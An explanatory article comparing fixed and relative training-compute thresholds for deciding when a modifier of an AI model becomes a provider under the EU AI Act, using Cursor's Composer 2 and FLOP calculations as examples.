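# Absolute and relative compute thresholds for modified AI models

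## What a modification trigger does and how training compute is counted

A modification trigger is a legal rule that determines when someone who changes an existing AI model takes on the duties of a developer. Such rules matter because training a large model is expensive, so many developers start from weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) that other companies have published, and train them further. In the European Union, a modifier counts as the developer of a new model if the change uses enough computation. Regulators can set the threshold as a fixed number of operations, as the European Commission proposed in April 2025, or as a share of the computation used to train the original model, as the Commission decided that July.

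One example is Composer 2, a programming model released in March 2026 by Cursor, a company that sells an AI-assisted code editor. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took a base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and trained it further on a large body of mostly code, then on simulated programming tasks. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. On those figures, the modification took about three times as much computation as the base model.

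A modification trigger determines who has to document Composer 2, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is capable enough, assess its risks. Each company can describe only its own contribution, which is Kimi K2.5 for Moonshot and the added code for Cursor. If Cursor had only adjusted the model's tone with a few thousand sample conversations, hardly anyone would call the result a new model. A trigger has to distinguish that kind of change from the one that produced Composer 2, preferably with a test that a modifier can apply before paying for the training.

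### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer has the model predict the next token in a text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run, which is different from the speed of a chip, measured in operations per second.

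For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Producing a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working backwards through the model to find the adjustments takes about twice as much again. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the formula to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

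6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

By the same arithmetic, modifying that model by training it on another 100 million tokens would take about 10^18 FLOP, or roughly three millionths of the original amount.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about 32. The Commission therefore also accepts a direct count of operations for the specific architecture, or a hardware estimate that multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. One image model in the annex took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

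Modifiers have several ways of changing weights, and they often combine them:

- Fine-tuning is further training on a small, targeted set of data, such as questions paired with good answers.
- Continued pre-training repeats the original kind of training on large amounts of raw text or code. Most of Cursor's first stage was of this kind, with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks at the end.
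- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts (called rollouts), and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout for Composer 2 is a whole working session in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- Low-rank adapters leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of additional ones. For a square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 adds two thin tables that together hold less than 1% as many numbers.

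The compute used to modify a model can be only loosely related to the size of the change. Training an adapter updates less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but every training token still passes forwards and backwards through the full model. Most of the compute saving comes from skipping the update calculations for the frozen weights, and those calculations are about a third of the operations in full fine-tuning.

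### Why regulators count compute

Compute is a proxy for things that are harder to measure, especially what a model can do. The Commission considered identifying general-purpose models by a list of capabilities but judged this infeasible because such models have so many different uses. Compute combines the size of the model and the quantity of its training data into one number that a developer can calculate without running any tests.

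*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the practice. One of its arguments is that a developer can estimate a large training run's compute in advance, because it has to reserve the chips before the run begins, whereas capability tests need a model to test. EU law relies on this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold for the most capable models, even if training is still under way. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can also check compute. Because compute rises with spending, a high threshold does not apply to small developers.

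Their other main argument is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error on text falls as the compute used to train it rises. Lower error tends to go with greater ability across many tasks. The link between compute and capability is far from perfect, and Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. The precautions required of developers would then depend on tests of the models themselves.

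The argument from timing applies to modifications about as well as to new models, but the argument from capability does not automatically apply, because the scaling laws describe models trained from scratch. A modifier starts with a model that already has abilities, and the FLOP added afterwards measure neither the strength of those abilities nor the effect of the extra training on them. Training on a narrow set of data may leave general ability unchanged. It may also improve ability substantially with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They conclude that regulators have no empirical basis for adding fine-tuning compute to the total, and recommend counting only the original large run.

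They also left out fine-tuning compute because it hardly mattered. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and the largest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. That was a fair description in 2024, but the figure for Composer 2 is roughly 300%, so a rule that ignored everything after pre-training would miss three quarters of the compute used to train it.

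There is also some evidence that compute predicts improvement within a single kind of modification. Cursor took a smaller open model with 30 billion parameters, gave copies of it three different amounts of continued pre-training, and then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to each. The copies with lower prediction error at the start of reinforcement learning scored higher after a fixed number of steps. More compute therefore produced a better programming model, at least with this recipe. The experiment covers only one base model and measures only code, so it does not show whether the same number of FLOP would bring a similar improvement with a different method, a different base model or a less specialised goal.

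### The EU rules in outline

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As an indicative test, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The test allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

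The Act's second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher than the first. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

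The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

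The Act covers modifiers in two of its recitals, the explanatory passages at its head. Under recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Act does not specify when a modified model becomes a new one, and the modification trigger is meant to fill this gap. The Commission reads the law as making a modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since July 2025, its indicative test has been whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the base model. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification.

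Assuming that Robinson's split is roughly right and that Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Moonshot remains responsible for describing Kimi K2.5, and Cursor has to describe its own training and the data it used. The division is less clear for systemic risk. The Commission explicitly limits a modifier's duties on documentation, copyright policy and the training summary to the modification. It states no matching limit for risk assessment, and a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the full set of additional duties.

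Who does the training matters as much as how much training is done. If Moonshot had carried out the same training itself, or had hired Cursor to do it, the Commission would treat the result as a later stage in the life of Kimi K2.5 and not as a new model. It can be difficult to determine who did the modifying. According to a statement from Moonshot reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement, rather than just downloading the weights. The Commission assesses such arrangements case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

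Modifiers may also change a model many times. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), advises them to keep a continuous record in case a series of small changes adds up to a new model. For its next release, Composer 2.5, Cursor instead went back to the open Kimi weights and trained from there, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcement (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can now demand information, evaluate models, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027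 to comply. The guidelines, including the test for modifiers, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Three ways to draw the line

Let B be the base model's training compute and M the compute spent on the modification. A trigger built on these quantities can take three forms:

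- An absolute threshold compares M with a fixed number of FLOP, whatever the base model.
- A relative threshold compares M ÷ B, the compute share, with a fixed fraction.
- A running-total threshold compares B + M with a fixed number of FLOP.

The choice of threshold determines which modifiers the rule covers. Suppose a modifier uses 10^24 FLOP, the running-total threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the relative threshold is one third. If the base model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the running total passes 10^25 and only the running-total threshold applies. If the base is the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Commission's annex, the compute share is about 2.7 and only the relative threshold applies. An absolute threshold at 10^25 would cover neither case, while one at 10^23 would cover both. Regulators could also leave compute aside and compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. Pacchiardi,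 Burden and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service.

"Relative" can also describe a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call these frontier-connected thresholds and are interested in them because of the regulator's workload. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year than the year before, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run would stay at a median of 14 to 16 a year.

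A frontier-relative threshold depends on the date and is the same for everyone on that date. A threshold relative to the base model depends on which model the modifier picked, and does not change when someone else trains a larger one. In 2023, the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. One third of the compute used to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model is about 1.2 × 10^23, roughly forty times less, and a modification of that size may produce a model far below the frontier. EU law also has a frontier-relative element, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, but the 10^25 threshold used as a proxy for it stays fixed until the Commission amends it.

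## The case for a fixed number of operations

A modifier needs little information to apply an absolute threshold. The modifier gets the parameter count with the weights, chooses the number of training tokens, and compares the resulting compute with the figure in the rule. The modifier does not need to know the history of the base model, which is much harder to find out. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute for scientific information, sampled published models for its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) and found that parameter counts were usually easy to establish, but token counts were harder. It noted that neither is public for OpenAI's popular models.

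A fixed number also treats two companies that do the same amount of training the same way, whichever base models they picked. This makes the rule easier to enforce. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. A regulator needs only that figure to apply an absolute threshold, but to apply a relative one it also has to know which base model the customer started from and how much compute the base model's developer used, possibly years earlier and on another continent.

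A compute threshold can also be expressed as a cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, a modification trigger of 3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about $2 million of computation, so a start-up or university group with a smaller budget can ignore it. But an absolute threshold protects small actors only if the regulator sets it high enough, since a trigger of 3 × 10^21 FLOP would correspond to about $2,100.

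### The AI Office's draft of April 2025

The Commission's AI Office proposed both figures on 22 April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document open for comment for a month. The Office started from a principle of EU product law that a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It reasoned that a modifier should become a provider only if the change has a significant bearing on the reasons for a provider's duties. Those reasons differ between the ordinary duties, such as documentation, and the additional duties that come with systemic risk, so the Office set separate thresholds.

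The threshold for ordinary duties was a third of the one in the Office's proposed test for general-purpose models. The Office had looked at four models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, which took from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It proposed that a model that generates text or images counts as general-purpose at 10^22 FLOP, which put the threshold for modifications at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The Office expected a modification of this size to change a model's behaviour significantly, including its generality and capabilities, in ways that authorities and companies building on the model might need to know about. It also expected such a modification to involve a lot of data, which would justify asking for a copyright policy and a training summary. These duties would cover only the modification. The Office offered no measurements of modified models to justify using a third.

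For the systemic-risk duties, the Office proposed two conditions, depending on the base model:

- If the base model already counted as posing systemic risk, the modifier would take on the duties once the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk line.
- If the base model did not count as posing systemic risk, the modifier would take on the duties once the base model's compute and the modification's compute added up to more than 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

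A modifier who met either condition would have to assess the risks of the whole modified model and notify the Commission.

In the April draft, "a third" meant a third of a number in the rules, 10^22 or 10^25, so the result was the same for every base model. The Commission's July test takes a third of whatever the base model used. The draft also treated companies more uniformly. The Office proposed the same figures for developers that modify their own models, so further training by Moonshot could have created a new model, as Cursor's did.

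The Office chose 3 × 10^24 FLOP because it thought the original provider could not reasonably be expected to have allowed for so large a change in its own risk assessment. It called the figure forward-looking, and assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly and that "few or no modifications" reached the threshold. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, went further, telling European companies that they were unlikely to be affected and that no publicly available model met either of the one-third figures.

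That seems unlikely for the lower figure. One of the Office's own examples, a language model with a billion parameters, took 4,830 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A single server with eight of those chips could do that in 25 days.

The assumption about the higher figure was more reasonable, but it probably held for less than a year. Training Kimi K2.5 on about 5 trillion tokens would have taken 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot very likely used more tokens than that, since even the small model in the Commission's July annex was trained on 36 trillion. If Cursor then added three times the base model's compute, as Robinson's split implies, Composer 2 passed 3 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2026.

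### Adding the base and the modification together

A running-total threshold, which adds the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it, closes a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Suppose a developer has a model just below a regulatory threshold and wants a more capable one. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold. If the developer instead uses the same extra compute to fine-tune the existing model, and the rules ignore fine-tuning, it may get similar abilities without any of the duties. The AI Office had a related worry about base models below 10^25 FLOP. Nobody would have assessed them for systemic risk, so if a modification took the total above that line, any systemic risks would have gone unexamined.

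A running total loses the main convenience of an absolute threshold, because the modifier has to know the base model's compute. The Office therefore exempted modifiers who could not reasonably know it. That is fair to modifiers, but it lets a base developer exempt everyone who builds on its model by keeping its compute secret. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for banks, complained in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that modifiers depend on what upstream providers tell them and that providers are not always willing to disclose compute. This problem affects the running total and any relative threshold, but not a fixed limit on the modification's compute alone.

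The two conditions also create a large jump, at the systemic-risk threshold, in how much compute a modifier can add. A modifier who adds just over 10^23 FLOP to a base model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 takes on the full systemic-risk duties, but one who starts from a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 can add more than thirty times as much before any duties apply. The jump follows from the Office's reasoning, since only the larger base model has had a risk assessment. But it makes whoever adds the last 1% of the compute responsible for assessing the whole model.

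Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a way to avoid this. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and they proposed counting fine-tuning towards that total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that level because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. Their design therefore keeps a running total but uses a relative threshold to decide which fine-tuning counts towards it. With a base model at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, fine-tuning would count only if it used more than about 1.5 × 10^24.

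California's legislators have used both designs. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It set a separate threshold for fine-tuning such a model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Its successor, *California SB 53* (2025), is now law and uses a running total of 10^26 operations that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that total must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 defines a developer by the computing power "the person has used", so it is unclear whether modifiers must count the operations someone else used to train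 the base model.

### What a fixed number means in data

Modifiers usually plan in tokens, so it helps to translate a fixed number of operations into data. By the usual formula for training compute, a modification that trains a model with P parameters on D additional tokens exceeds a cutoff A when

D > A ÷ (6 × P)

The more parameters the base model uses on each token, the fewer tokens it takes to reach the cutoff:

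| Parameters used per token | Added tokens at 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Added tokens at 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 500 billion | 500 trillion |
| 32 billion (Kimi K2.5) | 16 billion | 16 trillion |
| 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 7.1 trillion |
| 405 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 trillion |

A book of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens. At the lower cutoff, someone who modifies the 405-billion-parameter model can train it on about 9,000 books' worth of text before becoming a provider, while someone who modifies the 1-billion-parameter model can use almost 4 million. The higher cutoff is practically out of reach for a model with a billion parameters, since reaching it would take 500 trillion tokens, about fourteen times the data used to train the small model in the Commission's annex.

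These figures are for full fine-tuning or continued pre-training. Training a low-rank adapter takes roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the modifier can use about one and a half times as much data before reaching the cutoff. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate rollouts. If that computation counts, the modifier reaches the cutoff with fewer training tokens.

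### The same data on different models

The table illustrates the main objection to an absolute threshold. Suppose a company has 5 billion tokens of legal text. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on them takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, four times the April figure for ordinary duties. Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, just under that figure, and training the 1-billion-parameter model takes only a hundredth of it.

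The mismatch is just as large when the modification is measured against the original training. For the one-billion-parameter model that took 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a modifier could almost double the total training compute without becoming a provider. For a base model that took 10^25 FLOP, a modifier would become a provider at 0.03% of the original compute, and few people would expect so little extra training to produce a new model in any ordinary sense.

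A defender of the fixed number can reply that the authorities have good reason to care more about the large model. It starts with far more ability, so a modification could make it dangerous in ways that no amount of extra training would make a one-billion-parameter model. This is a good reply for systemic risk, because the systemic-risk duties depend on the resulting model's capabilities, and a small base model rightly drops out of the table at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

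The reply is much weaker for the ordinary duties. A training summary describes data, and the 5 billion tokens of legal text are the same whether the company uses them on a large model or a small one. If the purpose is to find out about new training data, counting tokens would be more direct. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, mention the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative because modifiers may not always be able to work out their compute accurately. Documentation is a harder case, because other companies are meant to learn from it how the model's behaviour has changed, and the table cannot show whether 5 billion tokens change a large model more or less than a small one.

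### Narrow changes and cheap changes

Industry respondents to the consultation worried mostly that the threshold would catch harmless modifications. AFME agreed that compute is currently the best measure of how much someone has modified a model, but rejected it as the measure of a model's generality. It wanted to exclude models fine-tuned for narrow tasks in a single field, and suggested that a modifier should become a provider only if the modification significantly widens the range of tasks the model can perform or the kinds of input and output it handles. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) called the threshold arbitrary and similarly argued that a company adjusting a model "to perform a narrow function, like filtering emails" should not have the same duties as the developer of a large, broadly capable model.

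Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100,000 emails of 500 tokens each takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the April figure, so the email filter would not reach it. AFME's members have more reason for concern. A bank that trained the same model on 10 billion tokens of financial documents would use 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP and exceed the figure, even if it wanted the model only for credit assessment. The bank might avoid having to document the added training by showing that the result was no longer a general-purpose model, since the Office's draft applied only to modified models that were still general-purpose. The Office asked for examples, but AFME named no actual model that the figure would have wrongly covered, and FIZ Karlsruhe answered that it knew of none.

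FIZ Karlsruhe was more concerned about the modifications the threshold would not cover. It cited fine-tuning a model for disinformation as an example of a modification that falls below the systemic-risk figure but still changes the model's risks in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. Williams and colleagues make the same point about removing a model's safeguards, which can take only a small amount of fine-tuning. No workable cutoff would cover such changes. A regulator would have to set the figure at about 4 × 10^18 FLOP to cover a modification that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, and would then also have to deal with an enormous number of harmless modifications.

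This is a serious weakness, but it is no reason to prefer a relative threshold. Williams and colleagues list a fixed amount of compute and a percentage of the original compute as a single criterion with the same drawbacks. Both miss changes that use little compute, both are somewhat arbitrary, and a modifier can stay below either by stopping a little early. Heim and Koessler respond to the last point that using less compute generally produces a less capable model. This discourages large reductions, but a modifier who stops at 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10^21 loses very little capability, though the regulator does not lose much either.

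Modifications that take little compute are better covered by criteria other than a compute threshold. Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme that would apply only to modifications of models that are already regulated. Anyone who knowingly and significantly altered such a model's safeguards would come under the rules, however little compute they used. So would anyone with other reasons to believe that a modification could have created an unacceptable risk, and heavy use of compute would be one warning sign. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the compute level for this warning sign "very high" at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for original developers. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the AI Office proposed.

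FIZ Karlsruhe rejected compute as a measure of both models and modifications, but it proposed a compromise in case the Commission insisted on using it. Models below a very low threshold would never count as general-purpose, models above a high one always would, and the authorities would weigh other evidence for those in between. FIZ Karlsruhe proposed this for classifying models, but the same scheme could apply to modifications. The drawback would be that modifiers in the middle range could no longer determine their status before training just by calculating compute.

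### How quickly a fixed number ages

A fixed threshold that suits today's models may not suit next year's. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the compute used for modifications grows at the same rate, a modification that uses a tenth of the threshold today will have a successor that reaches it in about 20 months. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a threshold that once exempted small companies gradually begins to include them. Both trends are reasons to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they get more capability out of the same compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move.

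The Office had said it might update the figures as technology develops. BSA argued that a threshold that needs constant revision makes it difficult for companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, to plan their investments. FIZ Karlsruhe also expected continual adjustments, in part because developers would optimise their models to stay below the threshold. It preferred benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, but conceded that regulators would have to keep revising those too. The qualitative tests BSA wanted would not need a new number every few years, but a company would find it harder to predict how a regulator would apply them to a model it had not yet trained.

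Legislators can keep a fixed number useful for longer. The $10 million condition in SB 1047 would have helped as computation became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the condition would have made no difference at first. After a little over two years of falling prices, it would have begun to exempt modifiers who reached the compute figure for less than $10 million. SB 53 instead requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour keeping a fixed number and revising it on a schedule that companies know in advance.

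The April figure for ordinary duties became outdated sooner than any of these arguments implied. In July 2025, the Commission raised its proposed test for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. If it had kept the April formula, the trigger for modifiers would also have risen tenfold, to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone modifying a 70-billion-parameter model could then have trained it on almost 80 billion tokens before becoming a provider, up from 7 billion three months earlier.

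## The case for a share of the original model's compute

In its final guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission replaced the fixed numbers with a share of the base model's training compute. A modifier now becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of that compute (M ÷ B > 1/3). At exactly one third, the modification accounts for a quarter of the finished model's total training compute.

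The size of this change is easy to miss because the European Commission's April draft also used "a third", but of a fixed figure. Some lawyers have confused the two. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the drafts, lists the threshold as unchanged. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The trigger for ordinary duties for someone modifying it rose from about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^25, or roughly 4,000 times higher.

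### What the Commission adopted

The Commission also dropped the AI Office's April proposal to presume that a modifier above the threshold was a provider. The July threshold is only an "indicative criterion", and Orrick points out that the guidelines no longer mention presumptions for classifying general-purpose models either. Since the compute share is only evidence that a modification has significantly changed the model, a modifier could in principle count as a provider below one third, or not count as one above it.

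It is unclear how often that will happen. The European Commission gives examples of exceptions to its test for general-purpose models, such as a model that meets the criterion but can only generate music. It gives no examples for modifiers and says only that every case needs its own assessment. The Commission makes the threshold look firmer in its public FAQ, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

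The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have changed since 18 July 2025, the date of the only version on their page in May 2026. The Commission left room to revise them. It described its criterion for modifications as mainly forward-looking, because few modifications met it at the time, and expected more to do so as modifiers used more compute.

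The European Commission bases the threshold on three expectations about modifications this large:

- The model's properties will change in ways that matter to authorities and to companies building on the model, which justifies asking the modifier for documentation.
- The modifier will have used a significant amount of data, which justifies asking for a copyright policy and a training summary.
- If the base model already posed systemic risk, the modified model will pose a significantly different risk that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This justifies the full systemic-risk duties.

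The AI Office had given almost the same reasons in April for much lower figures. For Llama 3.1 405B, its draft implied that a modification would significantly change the model's behaviour at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and that Meta could no longer be expected to have foreseen the change in systemic risk at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In July, both figures became 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission published no measurements of modified models to support the increase, so these reasons do little to show that one third is the right fraction. The only new argument it gave in July was for using a fraction at all.

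### Why the number of parameters drops out

Modifying a model usually means training it on additional data, which takes more compute when the model has more parameters. The European Commission wanted to treat models equally regardless of their parameter count, and in particular to avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

The usual formula for training compute shows how a share achieves this. If the model uses the same P parameters in both rounds of training, then

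M = 6 × P × added tokens

B = 6 × P × original tokens

M ÷ B = added tokens ÷ original tokens

The six and the P cancel, and the one-third criterion becomes a rule about data: a modifier becomes a provider when

added tokens > original tokens ÷ 3

Under the April figure, the status of the company with 5 billion tokens of legal text depended on the size of the base model. If a 405-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model were both originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, training either one on the legal text uses 0.03% of its original compute, far below the threshold.

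The cancellation is exact only for full fine-tuning and continued pre-training. Training a low-rank adapter takes about a third less compute per token, so reaching the threshold takes half as many tokens as the original training used, rather than a third. In reinforcement learning, the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold depends on whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts.

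The Commission could have made a further argument from scaling laws. In their simplest form, the reducible part of a model's prediction error E falls as a power of training compute C:

E = k × C^(−a)

where k and a are constants. Adding a third to the compute multiplies this error by (4/3)^(−a), whether C was 10^23 or 10^25. Equal shares would therefore bring equal proportional improvements, while a fixed number of FLOP would transform a small model and barely affect a large one. This supports a relative threshold as a measure of how much a model has changed. The argument is only suggestive, though, because modifiers often switch to narrower data than the broad mixtures behind the scaling laws. It also gives no reason to think that equal proportional improvements are equally dangerous.

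A threshold set as a share of the original model's compute also stays suitable for longer than a fixed number. If developers use four times as much compute for their base models each year, a threshold of one third of that compute also grows fourfold, and the Commission does not have to keep revising it. A company that trains the newest base model on a given amount of additional data stays in the same position relative to the threshold, as long as developers keep training base models on similar numbers of tokens.

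The relative threshold also resolves much of the industry's complaint about harmless modifications. The bank with 10 billion tokens of financial documents would have exceeded the April figure, but it would exceed one third of the original model's compute only if the base model's developer had used fewer than 30 billion tokens. Developers use far more than that to train a model with 70 billion parameters. The European Commission presents this leniency as deliberate and says the threshold is high enough to exempt most fine-tuning.

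### What stays unequal

Without the parameter count, the test depends on how many tokens the original model was trained on, which varies widely between developers. The Commission's annex lists six small language models with known token counts. The table below adds Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens, and compares how much data a modifier can add under each rule before taking on the ordinary duties.

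| Parameters | Original tokens | Added tokens at one third | Added tokens at 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 12 trillion | 830 billion |
| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 6 trillion | 320 billion |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion | 290 billion |
| 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4 trillion | 200 billion |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 190 billion |
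| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 130 billion |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 15.6 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 1.2 billion |

Under the relative threshold, a company that used 5 trillion tokens to modify the model with 2.5 billion parameters would become a provider. It would not if it used them on the smaller model with 1.7 billion, which was originally trained on three times as much data. Among the six small models, allowances vary more under the relative threshold, where the largest is eleven times the smallest, than under the fixed April figure, where it is about six times. When Llama 3.1 405B is included, the relative threshold is much more even, because its ratio stays at eleven while the ratio under the April figure grows to almost 700.

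One argument for counting the original tokens is that another trillion may well change a model trained on 36 trillion tokens less than one trained on 3.3 trillion. But this argument concerns the size of the change, while a training summary is supposed to tell the public, including copyright holders, what data went into a model. An author whose books are among the added tokens has the same interest in the summary whichever base model the company picked.

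The mismatch is larger when the original developer repeated data. The developer of the 2.6-billion-parameter model had 61 billion tokens and trained on them 164 times, which the European Commission counts as about 10 trillion training tokens. A modifier could train this model once on 3.3 trillion tokens of new text, more than fifty times the distinct text in the original data, and still use only about one third of the original compute. The modifier would have supplied almost all of the distinct text used to train the model without having to publish a summary of it.

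Even if they train on the data only once, modifiers can use a great deal of it under the thresholds without documenting it. At 130,000 tokens per book, modifiers of Llama 3.1 405B can use about 40 million books' worth of text before becoming providers, compared with about 9,000 under the April draft. The Commission is surely right to expect that a modification above one third involves a significant amount of data, but many modifications below one third do too.

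### Leniency to large models and harshness to small ones

Critics can argue that the relative threshold is too lenient on companies that modify the largest models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the trigger is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is higher than the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. The trigger is also higher than 10^25 for any other base model trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could train Llama 3.1 405B for another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on a provider's duties under the criterion. A company that used the same compute to train a model from scratch would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and assess its risks, even though the first company started with a model that was already very capable.

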